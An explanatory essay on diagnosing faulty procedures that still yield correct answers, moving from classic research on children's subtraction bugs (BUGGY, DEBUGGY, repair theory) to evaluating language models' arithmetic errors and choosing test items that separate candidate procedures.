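# Diagnosing flawed procedures that still give correct answers in trained models

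## How a faulty procedure can pass a test

Diagnostic testing means choosing questions so that the answers show how somebody arrived at them. Unlike an ordinary test, which counts right answers, a diagnostic test also uses the wrong ones, because a particular mistake often points to a particular method. Cognitive scientists made the idea precise in the 1970s while studying children's arithmetic. Part of it applies to trained models, the kind of computer program behind chatbots, which can also reach a right answer by a faulty method.

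To work out 305 − 117 on paper, a student has to borrow in the units column, because 5 is smaller than 7, but the next column holds a zero. American schools teach students to change the 3 in the hundreds column to a 2, change the zero to a 9, and add ten to the 5. The columns then give 8, 8 and 1, so the answer is 188. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, described a student who skips only the step of changing the zero to a 9. The units column still gives 8. In the tens column, the student has 0 − 1, borrows from the hundreds again, and writes 9. The hundreds column is then 1 − 1, so the answer is 98.

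When the student borrows one hundred from the hundreds column, ten of it goes to the units, and the other ninety should appear as a 9 in the tens. Without that 9, the answer is 90 too small. But the same student correctly gets 198 for 315 − 117, because the tens column of 315 holds a 1 and the step for zeros is never needed.

The student's *procedure* is the method he or she actually uses to get from question to answer, whether or not anybody taught it. The missing step is a *bug*, a fault defined precisely enough to predict which items the student will get wrong and what the wrong answers will be. Knowing only that a student "has trouble with zeros", we could predict roughly where the student will fail, but not that the answer will be 98. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) accepted that a bug existed only if it reproduced the student's answers on an entire test.

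A *slip* is an unsystematic error that does not follow from the procedure in use, such as writing 5 for 7 − 3 once and getting it right the next time. Experts make slips too. The student's 198 is a *false correct*, a correct answer produced by a wrong procedure. VanLehn's sample of the student's work contains a less obvious one, 702 − 11 = 691. The top number has a zero in the middle, but the borrowing starts at the zero and does not have to pass over it, so the bug stays out of sight. (The student also had a second bug, and answered 34 − 14 with 24.)

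How often a bug changes the answer depends on the questions. Its *trigger rate* is the share of items in a given distribution on which it does so, where a distribution is a pool of possible items together with how often each kind appears. Suppose a school's worksheets never require borrowing across a zero. A student who borrows by taking one from the nearest nonzero digit to the left, and leaves any zeros in between unchanged, will get correct answers on those worksheets. This rule is a *shortcut*, a rule that works because of a regularity in the training or test data and fails where that regularity is absent. When the class starts subtracting from numbers like 305, the student meets a *distribution shift*, a change from the kind of inputs someone learned or was tested on to a different kind later. The student's marks fall even though the procedure hasn't changed.

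### BUGGY and DEBUGGY

Teachers had long known that pupils make systematic errors, but there was no notation for these errors exact enough for a computer to run. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) broke addition and subtraction into networks of small subprocedures, many of which had one or more faulty versions as well as the correct one. The researchers could switch in a faulty version and run the network to print out what a student with that fault would write. They built this into a game called BUGGY, in which teachers set problems for a simulated student with a hidden bug and then had to produce the student's answers themselves.

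Brown and colleagues found that children who get sums wrong are "remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedure, and they argue against the view that such children are careless. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, one boy wrote down the digit to be carried and dropped the units digit, but for much of a school year his teacher thought his errors were random. On one word problem, he correctly set up the sum 2975 + 1828 but worked it out as 3191. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

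Burton then wrote DEBUGGY, a program that searched real students' tests for bugs that would explain their answers. According to VanLehn, analysis of data from thousands of students found 76 different subtraction bugs. In one set of 1,147 tests he describes, 112 had no errors, 239 had only slips, and DEBUGGY found bugs in 375. The bug in the 305 − 117 case, which the catalogue lists as Borrow-Across-Zero, was part of 33 of those 375 diagnoses. DEBUGGY could not diagnose the remaining 421 tests, more than a third of the total.

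### How many random items it takes

Let *p* be a bug's trigger rate on a given distribution of items. If the student makes no slips and has no other bug, expected accuracy on that distribution is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* items drawn at random from it all fail to trigger the bug is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For Borrow-Across-Zero, one can work out *p* by counting all pairs of three-digit numbers with the larger on top. The bug affects the answer when the top number has a zero in the tens place and a smaller units digit than the bottom number. There are 45 ways to choose the units digits, 10 choices for the bottom tens digit, and 36 ways to choose the hundreds digits, since the top one must be larger. That makes 36 × 10 × 45 = 16,200 pairs out of 404,550, or 4.0%, and the student gets the tens digit wrong in every one of them.

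A student with this bug should therefore score about 96%. On a test of 20 random items, the bug causes no wrong answers about 44% of the time and exactly one another 37% of the time, so the student scores 95% or better on roughly four in five such tests. A teacher who sees 19 out of 20 will reasonably attribute the one wrong answer to a slip.

A tester needs 74 random items to have a 95% chance of seeing the bug at least once. The number is generally close to 3/*p*, so detecting a bug with a trigger rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 items. The single item 305 − 117 is enough if the student makes no slips. It also distinguishes this bug from the habit of always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, which would give a different answer, 212.

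The 4% figure depends on the questions as well as the bug. On two-digit problems the trigger rate is zero, because the top number never has a zero in the tens place with a digit to its left. If the teacher always puts a zero in the middle of a three-digit top number, the rate rises to 44.5%. A procedure's accuracy on one pool of questions can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

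### Why training does not settle the procedure

Bugs can arise when the examples a student learns from fit more than one rule, and this case bears directly on trained models. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, argued that students learn arithmetic mainly by generalising from worked examples, whatever the teacher says aloud. Every American curriculum VanLehn knew of introduced borrowing with two-column problems such as 65 − 19, where the adjacent column, which is the correct one to borrow from, is also the leftmost. A student who learns to borrow from the leftmost column will get all of these problems right, but will answer 365 − 109 with 166 instead of 256. Six of the 375 diagnosed students did this.

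A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. A language model, which takes in text and produces text that continues it, may have billions of them. Nobody writes down a method of subtraction for the model. During training, a second program feeds it examples, compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the desired output more likely. After enough rounds, the model can subtract. The people who trained it know the examples and its score, but may still not know what procedure it uses.

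Many language models go through a further training stage called reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for doing well. In the simplest scheme, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an outcome reward, a checker gives 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If two procedures give the same answer to every training question, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favor the correct one. If they differ on a share *p* of the training questions, the faulty one loses reward only on that share. When the inputs that trigger the fault are rare, the reward may favor the correct procedure only weakly.

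Researchers have seen this happen on a small scale. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes small transformers, the type of network that underlies language models, trained on sums of 5 to 15 digits. The early ones failed on long chains of carries and borrows. After the researchers added more such problems to the training data, many of the resulting networks exceeded 99.999% accuracy. Adding problems this way helps only people who already know which inputs trigger the fault.

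An outcome reward applies to a whole solution, so when the answer is correct, it also credits any wrong steps as much as the sound ones. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) judged each step separately in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In the solutions that reached a correct answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong. Some of these may be slips that the model would not repeat, rather than bugs.

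When several procedures score equally well, which one a model learns depends partly on chance. *Patterning* (2026) reports an experiment with two rules for classifying strings of brackets. One rule checks only that there are as many closing brackets as opening ones, and the other checks that the brackets nest properly. Both rules classified all the training data the same way. Across 100 training runs that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the examples, most models learned the counting rule and some learned the nesting rule. Their answers differed only on new strings, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one.

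The mix of examples also mattered. When the researchers changed how often certain examples appeared, all 100 models learned the counting rule, although the two rules still agreed on every example. Training data can therefore favor one of two procedures even when no example distinguishes them. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), D'Amour and colleagues concluded in 2022 that models with equivalent scores on data held back from training can behave quite differently under stress tests, and that the results of those tests should determine which model to believe.

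Subtraction provides an example from full-sized language models too. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on problems of the form *a* − *b*, half with the larger number first and half with the smaller first. All eight were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect when the answer was positive but scored below 5% when it was negative, a difference hidden by its overall score of about 57%. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a primary-school worksheet, where the larger number always comes first.

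The wrong answers were often the right number without its minus sign, as if 3 − 7 were 4. OLMo-2-32B got 14% of the negative problems right, but 97% if the sign is ignored, so dropping the minus sign is close to a proper bug in that model. For Qwen3-8B, ignoring the sign raises the figure only from 4% to 37%, so most of its errors need another explanation. The fault can largely be fixed, since the instruction-trained versions of these models scored between 88% and 100% on the same kind of problem. Jobanputra and colleagues suspect that the extra training data helped by including subtractions with negative answers, and they confirmed that OLMo-2's data, which is open, contains such problems.

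In that case, the two halves of the test were obvious things to compare, but an evaluator usually has to work out where to look. The evaluator first lists the *candidate procedures*, the correct and faulty ones they consider possible before testing. They then pick items to which the candidates give different answers, and word them so that the model does not fail for some unrelated reason. After the test, they compare the model's answers with those each candidate would have produced, allowing for slips and intermittent bugs. If one candidate fits, they use it to predict the answers to fresh items, and abandon it if the predictions fail.

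## Listing the faulty procedures a model might use

An evaluator can build a list of candidate procedures by altering the correct procedure, by deriving faults from a theory of how they arise, by working out which other rules fit the training examples, or by collecting wrong answers and looking for patterns in them. Each approach misses faults that another would find, so using more than one helps.

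### Altering the correct procedure

Brown and colleagues called the network behind BUGGY a *procedural network*. Each node is a small procedure, such as adding up a column or writing a digit in the answer, with its purpose and one or more methods for carrying it out. Links show which other procedures each one uses. The breakdown stops at basic abilities such as recognising a digit or knowing left from right. Each correct method can be replaced with one of several faulty versions, on average two or three.

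One student's fault in addition was forgetting to clear the carry after using it. For 328 + 917, the units make 15, so the student writes 5 and carries 1. The tens make 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which produces no carry, but the student adds the old 1 again in the hundreds and gets 13 instead of 12. The answer is 1345, which is 100 too large. The same student gets 41 + 9 right, because there is no later column in which to add the leftover carry.

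Running the network predicts a bug's symptoms more reliably than reasoning about them does. Brown and colleagues noticed that people who try to predict the symptoms themselves often consider only the subskills used in one sample problem. For 15300 − 9522, they list more than twenty answers that bugs in the network would produce. The network also shows where else a fault should appear, since different skills share subskills. The boy who wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit in addition did the same in multiplication, where he worked out 8 × 6 = 48 and wrote 4.

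The main weakness is that faults missing from the network can't be diagnosed. If the network leaves out the step of copying the problem onto paper, it can't account for a student who writes 9s and later misreads them as 7s. Brown and colleagues had no automatic way to generate the faulty versions, so people had to think of them. They also had to allow for one fault leading to another. For example, a student who lines numbers up on the left gets 55 for 185 − 13, but 185 − 75 then seems impossible, so the student may start subtracting the smaller digit from the larger to get an answer.

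The approach also assumes that the learner's procedure is a small variation on the one taught. This is reasonable for a child who has had the lessons, but less so for a model, which may never have used the school method.

*MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) is a current library of this kind that covers much more than subtraction. It turns 101 documented student misconceptions, called malrules, into programs, drawing on 67 sources from education research. The topics run from whole-number arithmetic to early algebra. Each malrule comes with a program for the correct method, a program for the faulty one, automatic tests of the code, and a generator that fills numbers into question templates. The 498 templates can produce over a million distinct problems, and the generator chooses numbers that trigger the fault. For example, a student who borrows without reducing the next digit answers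 408 − 384 with 124 instead of 24. The same student says that a shop that sells 526 of its 561 items has 45 left instead of 35.

Chen and colleagues then tested nine language models with between 4 and 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In the main task, a model sees one wrong answer from a simulated student and has to predict that student's answer to another problem. The student might evaluate √(*x*² + 25) at *x* = 8 as 13, having simply added 8 and 5. The new problem might then ask for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 north, where the student would say 11. The models scored as follows:

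| Task | Five smaller models | Four larger models | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 63.3% | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| Predict the student's answer from a description of the misconception | 23.5% | 43.2% | 32.3% |
| Predict it from one wrong answer, same template | 47.2% | 67.2% | 56.1% |
| Predict it from one wrong answer, different template | 33.1% | 49.8% | 40.5% |
| Predict it from one wrong answer with working, same template | 57.1% | 74.1% | 64.6% |
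| Predict it from one wrong answer with working, different template | 39.0% | 55.9% | 46.5% |

These scores measure how well the models can imitate a faulty student, not whether the models have any of the bugs themselves. An evaluator can find out what answers a bug would lead to by running the faulty procedure as code, which gives the exact answer every time. Describing the bug to a language model in words and asking for the answers is less reliable. The best of the nine models was right only 53.9% of the time on that task, though stronger models may well do better.

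### Deriving bugs from a theory

Many alterations to a procedure give results unlike anything students do. Brown and VanLehn wanted a small set of principles that would generate the bugs students have and no others. In their repair theory, a student whose procedure is missing a piece gets stuck and improvises.

They wrote subtraction as twelve rules and deleted one at a time. With a rule missing, the procedure may reach an *impasse*, a step that the student cannot carry out, such as taking one from zero. The student then tries a *repair*, a general tactic for getting unstuck: skipping the step, giving up on the problem, going back to the last choice, or swapping the two digits in the column. Some repairs are ruled out by *critics*, which are constraints based on the student's sense of what subtraction should look like. One critic rules out a blank in the middle of the answer, and another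 rules out reducing the same digit twice. An impasse can also occur when the procedure's next step would violate a critic.

The theory can derive Borrow-Across-Zero, the bug that gives 98 for 305 − 117. The derivation starts by deleting the rule that changes a zero to a 9. In the units column, 5 is smaller than 7, so the student has to borrow. The next digit is a zero, which the student now skips, borrowing from the hundreds instead and changing the 3 to a 2. The units are then 15 − 7 = 8. In the tens column, the student faces 0 − 1 and has to borrow again. The only digit to borrow from is the 2, and reducing it a second time triggers the critic, so the student is stuck.

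Ignoring the objection leads to the answer 98. Other repairs to the same impasse lead to other bugs:

| Repair | Answer to 305 − 117 | Had researchers seen the bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the objection and reduce the 2 anyway | 98 | Yes |
| Skip the reduction but still add ten to the zero | 198 | Yes |
| Abandon the borrow, then swap the digits and write 1 | 118 | Yes |
| Abandon the borrow, then write 0, as nothing can be left | 108 | Yes |
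| Give up on the problem | 8 | No |

Candidates therefore come in families, and an evaluator who lists one member should consider the others. Brown and VanLehn suspected that students switch between members of the same family. They had seen students show one bug on a test and a different one a few days later, and their theory predicts that the two bugs will be different repairs to the same impasse. The evidence for this was still anecdotal when they wrote.

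A theory that could generate every possible procedure would cover every bug without explaining any of them. Brown and VanLehn therefore required theirs not to generate *star-bugs*, procedures so absurd that expert diagnosticians agree no student will ever have them. (Linguists put a star in front of sentences that no speaker would accept.) For example, deleting the rule for ordinary borrowing while keeping the rule for zeros would produce a student who can borrow correctly only from a zero, and who answers 3075 − 1298 with 2787. Students learn the ordinary case first, so the theory doesn't allow a general rule to disappear while its special case survives. Such constraints can also exclude real bugs. The critic against blanks rules out one star-bug, but it also rules out leaving a column empty when it needs a borrow, which some students do.

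The theory generated 33 procedures, of which 21 were known bugs, ten were bugs nobody had yet observed, one was a star-bug and one was correct. Three months earlier, only 16 of the 33 had been known bugs, so the theory had predicted some before anyone found them. But it failed to generate 68 of the 89 bugs in the researchers' catalogue. With nine more conditions under which a student might get stuck, it generated 43 of the 89. Brown and VanLehn left these conditions out of the theory because they had picked them to fit the data.

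I would be cautious about applying all this to models. A language model that answers directly can always produce more text, so it is unclear what would count as being stuck. The idea of being stuck may fit better when a model writes out its working. The ban on star-bugs is also harder to defend for models, since experts judge what is absurd from their experience with children.

### Rules that the training examples leave open

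Some bugs can arise without the student getting stuck. Brown and VanLehn quote a suggestion by Young and O'Shea that a student who has seen only problems that require borrowing may conclude that borrowing is part of subtraction and do it in every column. The habit of borrowing from the leftmost digit has a similar explanation, since it never causes an error on two-column practice problems.

An evaluator can search for such rules by listing the features that all the training examples share, writing a rule that relies on each feature, and keeping the rules that answer every example correctly. If the larger number always comes first in the training subtractions, "take the smaller number from the larger" is a candidate. If no training string distinguishes counting brackets from checking how they nest, counting is also a candidate. The evaluator can do this before the model makes any errors, and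 the list also shows where each fault should appear, which is on inputs without the shared feature. The method does not assume that models resemble students, which makes it more attractive for models than repair theory.

Listing the rules that fit a model's training examples requires access to those examples, and the data behind a large language model is vast and often secret. Any finite set of examples also fits an unlimited number of rules, and evaluators will tend to think of the ones that seem natural to people. Models, unlike people, receive text in chunks called tokens. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, receives a long number as groups of three digits, with any one or two left over at the end. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, which someone looking at the printed digits would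 have no reason to suspect.

Brown and VanLehn also doubted that overgeneralising from examples could explain many of the bugs they had seen in students, because those bugs seemed to require some invention.

### Starting from wrong answers

Collecting errors first avoids guessing which features matter. In *Automatic Diagnosis of Students’ Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018) built a system that infers from students' answers how they might have wrongly combined basic skills, without choosing from a list of known misconceptions. In data from about 300 students, 13% of the answers contained clear systematic mistakes, and the system reproduced 86% of those. On further investigation, 53% matched a known misconception exactly and 77% matched one at least in part.

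Language models can now propose candidate faulty procedures, if something else checks them. In *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, Killich and Vehlken (2026) had a language model suggest edits that would correct students' wrong formulas. An algorithm checked the edits, and the researchers grouped similar ones. In propositional logic, this recovered common mistakes that earlier researchers had found by hand.

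In *Learning to Make Mistakes*, Ross and Andreas (2025) use one model to propose a misconception that could explain a wrong answer, and another to simulate a student who has it. The proposal counts for more if the simulated student gives the original wrong answer. Suppose a question asks for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27, and a student answers 17. "Believes the range is the largest number in the list" reproduces the 17. "Does not subtract the smallest number from the largest" would fit almost any wrong answer, so it tends to fail this check. Reproducing one answer is still weak evidence, because several misconceptions can lead to the same answer to a question.

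Much error analysis is less precise than this. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts models' reasoning errors into classes, and the most common of the finer classes is applying an inappropriate theorem. *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis* (2026) uses a language model to suggest which mathematical concepts, or combinations of them, make a model likely to fail. Both kinds of label could help an evaluator decide where to look, but like "has trouble with zeros", they don't predict a particular wrong answer, so they don't specify a candidate procedure on their own.

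Bie and colleagues gave six language models 10,000 additions each, 100 for every length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. Two faults accounted for most of the errors. In a *misalignment*, the model adds as if one of the numbers had shifted sideways, so that its answer to 555555 + 123456 begins 567900, like the sum of 5555550 and 123456. The researchers counted an error as a misalignment only if the first six digits matched the shifted sum, which a random answer would do about 0.002% of the time. In a *close carry* error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. Together, the two faults explained 92.4% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5.

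Even so, close carry errors are not quite bugs, because one can predict their form and the columns where they might occur, but not which sums will go wrong. Bie and colleagues took problems with exactly fifteen close carries and counted how many carries each model got right before its first mistake. For some models, especially Gemma 3 27B, the counts were roughly what one would expect if the model had the same small, independent chance of failing at each close carry. Several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry, so a constant chance of failure doesn't fit all of them.

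A list made from errors is also specific to the models and prompt that produced them. Jobanputra and colleagues found the missing minus sign in the wrong answers of base models. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), five models wrote out their working for 48 short subtractions, 25 of them with negative answers, under a prompt that explicitly asked for the sign. The models gave the right sign in 237 of 240 cases.

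### Faults that no student has

Most of the candidate faulty procedures in the research on students come from watching people. If models go wrong in ways that people don't, a test built on those candidates could pass a model whose procedure is badly wrong. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) states this objection formally.

The paper argues that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong consistently. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function that marks every relevant example as valid or invalid. Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions such that anyone whose interpretation is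 in *H*, and who agrees with *c* on all of those questions, must hold *c*. An exam made of keystone questions can therefore certify that a person understands the concept.

The argument fails if a model can hold an interpretation outside *H*, because that interpretation might agree with *c* on the whole keystone but differ from *c* elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. They state that keystones are valid for models if models and people have the same possible interpretations, though it would be enough for models to have none that people lack. A list of candidate procedures plays the same role as *H*. Items that separate the correct procedure from every fault on the list may still fail to detect a fault that isn't on it.

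To see whether this happens, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as the keystone. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When judging whether an example was valid, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time (reported as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing). OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

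A definition may be too easy a keystone. When Mancoridis and colleagues added correct classifications to it, performance on further questions improved only modestly. They argue from examples, without a comparison group, that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. I find that plausible for the rhymes, but less so for game theory, where many students can recite a definition they can't apply.

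Another experiment tested whether the models were consistently wrong or just inconsistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then had to say in a separate query which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, scores averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.03 to 0.64 across models. An inconsistent model may not have a single faulty procedure for an evaluator to list.

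The researchers also devised an automatic check that needs no human labels. A model that answers a benchmark question correctly writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers. It also grades deliberately wrong answers, so it can't score well by approving everything. The average failure rate was 0.62, again on a scale where 1 means guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on potemkins, because the check misses any mistakes the model approves. But a slip in answering or grading also counts as a failure, so the figure is better evidence of unreliability than of stable misunderstandings that no human shares.

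All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. The argument doesn't depend on the rates, since a single fault outside *H* could invalidate a test.

Some evidence suggests that models' errors resemble students'. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) gave language models 3,202 multiple-choice questions with data on how often students had picked each option. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer roughly 50% to 59% of the time, compared with a third expected from picking among the three wrong options at random. However, test writers usually choose wrong options to match students' mistakes, so a model with a fault unlike any student's would still have had to pick one of them.

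Building the list from models' own errors, as Bie and colleagues did, is the natural reply to Mancoridis and colleagues because it removes the dependence on human misunderstandings. But the list may still be incomplete. Misalignment and close carries did not explain 37.1% of GPT-5's errors or 44.4% of Gemma 3 27B's. More seriously, errors reveal only the faults that the test inputs have triggered, and rarely triggered faults are among those a diagnostic test most needs to find. Working from the training examples can help, because it doesn't require a fault to have already caused an error.

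After several thousand tests of students' subtraction, Brown and VanLehn could say that new bugs had become rare. Someone evaluating models can similarly count how many new candidate procedures each batch of errors adds to the list. The list is unfinished as long as the total keeps rising. A total that has levelled off is evidence only about the kinds of input and the models tested so far.

### Recording an unknown procedure

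No list is certain to be complete, so the results need a category for answers that no candidate explains. Before testing, the evaluator should decide what counts as a match, as Bie and colleagues did with their six-digit rule. For each wrong answer, it is best to record the item, the exact answer and every candidate that predicts it. Bie and colleagues assigned each response to the first type it fitted, or to "other" if it fitted none. They found that the order made little difference, because only 543 responses fitted both main types, but it could matter much more with a longer list of similar candidates.

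The label "unknown procedure" is best reserved for readable wrong answers that match nothing on the list. If the model gives the same wrong answer when the evaluator repeats the item, an unlisted fault becomes more likely and a slip less likely. Answers that are garbled, or too few to support any diagnosis, should go under a separate label such as "not enough evidence", so that evaluators don't mistake a badly recorded test for strange behavior by the model.

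Sorting with a language model may make both categories too small. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared three language models with human judges in diagnosing students' difficulties from tutoring conversations. The models withheld a diagnosis on only 9% to 10% of items, compared with 21% in the human reference. When the models mislabelled a case, they most often called it a gap in conceptual understanding. Because all three tended to make the same errors, their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

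The published results should include the share of errors in each category alongside the named bugs. Unexplained answers are also the obvious place to look for new candidate bugs, which the evaluator should then test on fresh items.

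## Choosing items that tell the candidate procedures apart

A list of candidate procedures is useful only with items on which the candidates give different answers, and people tend to choose such items badly. Brown and colleagues recorded a team of teachers playing the BUGGY game, which began with one of the simulated student's wrong answers, 17 + 5 = 13. The teachers asked for 18 + 6 and 43 + 79, and the student answered 15 and 23. They concluded that whenever a column added up to ten or more, the student added the carry to the units digit of that sum and wrote the result in the same column. In 17 + 5, the units add up to 12, and 1 + 2 is 3, so the answer is 13.

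In BUGGY, they then had to predict the student's answers to new problems. For 21 + 39 they predicted 51, but the student, who was adding up all the digits, answered 15.

| Item | Carry added to the units digit | All digits added up |
|---|---|---|
| 17 + 5 | 13 | 13 |
| 18 + 6 | 15 | 15 |
| 43 + 79 | 23 | 23 |
| 21 + 39 | 51 | 15 |
| 51 + 1707 | 1758 | 21 |

The teachers had chosen items that looked like the first error, and the two explanations give the same answers on those items. Changing one digit would have told them apart, since 27 + 5 gives 23 under the first explanation and 14 under the second. The teachers tried larger numbers, including 51 + 1707, only after failing the check, and then they found the bug.

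A student teacher made a similar mistake with a simulated student who joined numbers together instead of adding them. He tried only sums whose bottom number had fewer digits than the top one, and decided that the student wrote the bottom digit after the top number. He predicted 812 for 8 + 12, but the answer was 128 because the student always put the single digit last. Brown and colleagues recommend considering at least two hypotheses at a time and choosing problems for which they predict different answers, a method doctors call differential diagnosis.

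### The prediction table

A *separating item* is an item to which two candidate procedures give different answers. To find such items, an evaluator can write each candidate as a program, run every program on every item in a pool, and record the results in a *prediction table*. Here is a small one for subtraction, with four candidates:

| Item | Correct | Smaller-from-larger | Borrow-Across-Zero | N − N = N |
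|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 315 − 117 | 198 | 202 | 198 | 198 |
| 305 − 117 | 188 | 212 | 98 | 188 |
| 47 − 27 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 |

A student with the smaller-from-larger bug takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column and never borrows. A student with the N − N = N bug writes the repeated digit when both digits in a column are equal, so 7 − 7 gives 7. This is the second bug of the student in the first section, who answered 24 for 34 − 14.

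Writing the candidates as programs forces the evaluator to settle details that a description in words can leave open. In 315 − 117, the tens column starts as 1 − 1, but borrowing turns it into 0 − 1. In the table, the N − N = N student compares the digits after borrowing. Comparing them before borrowing would give 218, so that procedure would be a different candidate.

The first row can't separate the candidates, because they all give the same answer. The other rows divide them into groups. An answer of 202 to 315 − 117 points to smaller-from-larger, but an answer of 198 leaves three candidates. The item 305 − 117 is more useful, because only the correct procedure and N − N = N give the same answer.

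### Selecting items

To compare items, the evaluator estimates before the test how likely the student or model is to use each candidate procedure. This probability is the candidate's prior. For a given item, let *p*ₐ be the total prior of the candidates that predict answer *a*. If the student or model follows its procedure without slips, the item's expected information, in bits, is the sum of −*p*ₐ log₂ *p*ₐ over all predicted answers. It takes one bit to identify one of two equally likely candidates and two bits to identify one of four.

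With equal priors, 58 − 23 provides no information. 315 − 117 and 47 − 27 each separate one candidate from the other three, providing 0.81 bits. The answers to 305 − 117 divide the candidates into groups of two, one and one, providing 1.5 bits.

The *greedy* method picks the item with the most expected information, works out which candidates that item would not tell apart, and then picks the item that best separates those. Here it first picks 305 − 117, which leaves only the correct procedure and N − N = N to separate. The second item, 47 − 27, separates them, so two items are enough to tell all four candidates apart.

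An evaluator who records only whether each answer is right or wrong needs three of these items. Smaller-from-larger and Borrow-Across-Zero both get 305 − 117 wrong and 47 − 27 right, so the evaluator has to add 315 − 117, which only smaller-from-larger gets wrong. Recording the answers themselves would distinguish the two procedures without the third item, because smaller-from-larger gives 212 for 305 − 117 and Borrow-Across-Zero gives 98.

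A larger pool may contain much better items. For example, 305 − 197 alone separates all four candidates. The correct answer is 108, smaller-from-larger gives 292, Borrow-Across-Zero gives 18, and N − N = N gives 198. Correct borrowing turns the zero into a 9 above another 9, so that column can expose both Borrow-Across-Zero and N − N = N. Of all pairs of three-digit numbers with the larger on top, 1,620 separate all four candidates without leaving the Borrow-Across-Zero student with nothing to borrow from. That is about one pair in 250, so a tester picking numbers at random is unlikely to find one quickly.

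Greedy selection doesn't always find the shortest test. Suppose there are nine equally likely candidates, and two items that each divide them into three groups of three. If no two candidates are in the same group on both items, those two items identify every candidate. Now suppose a third item divides the candidates into groups of four, two, one, one and one. It provides 2.06 bits, compared with 1.58 for each of the others, so the greedy method picks it first. Separating the group of four then requires both of the other items, so the test uses three items instead of two. For most purposes, an extra item or two adds little work.

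A more serious problem is that expected information gives little weight to unlikely candidates. An item that isolates a fault with a prior of 1% is worth only 0.08 bits, even if that fault would be the most harmful one to miss. The evaluator should therefore check that the finished set separates every pair of candidates that matters, preferably with more than one item so that a single slip can't decide the diagnosis.

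Direct evidence shows that selecting items helps with language models, although in a different task. *Forty Questions* (2026) tries to identify which of 94 models is answering, using only one-word answers. Ten questions chosen on separate samples identified the model 81% of the time with two answers per question, compared with 67.5% for ten random questions. The candidates in that task are whole models with known answering habits, and identifying them doesn't require knowing the procedure behind each habit.

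### Collisions

Two bugs *collide* on an item when they give the same wrong answer. Brown and colleagues describe a student called Max who answers 437 − 284 with 253. The teacher tells him that he forgot to reduce the 4 in the hundreds column when he borrowed, which would give 253. But Max subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column and has never borrowed, so he doesn't understand what the teacher means.

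The two procedures give the same answer only for some digits. If the top digit is *t* and the bottom digit *b* is larger, smaller-from-larger gives *b* − *t*, while someone who borrows writes 10 + *t* − *b*. These are equal only when *b* − *t* = 5, as in Max's tens column, 3 − 8. Of the 45 pairs of digits that require borrowing, five have a difference of 5. Changing 284 to 274 would make the answers 243 for smaller-from-larger and 263 for forgetting the reduction.

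Small numbers can be especially risky in algebra. In *Probe Before You Preach*, Xu and Yu (2026) consider a student who says that (−2)² is −4. The student may have squared the 2 and put the minus sign back, or may have multiplied −2 by the exponent. For (−*a*)ⁿ, with *n* at least 2, these rules give the same wrong answer only when *a* and *n* are both 2.

A follow-up question that separates two faulty rules can still fail to separate one of them from the correct procedure. For example, (−2)³ separates the two faulty rules, but the one that puts the minus sign back gives the correct answer, −8. Xu and Yu propose checking every pair of candidates, including the correct procedure, before using a follow-up. The item (−3)² passes this check because the correct answer is 9 and the faulty rules give −9 and −6.

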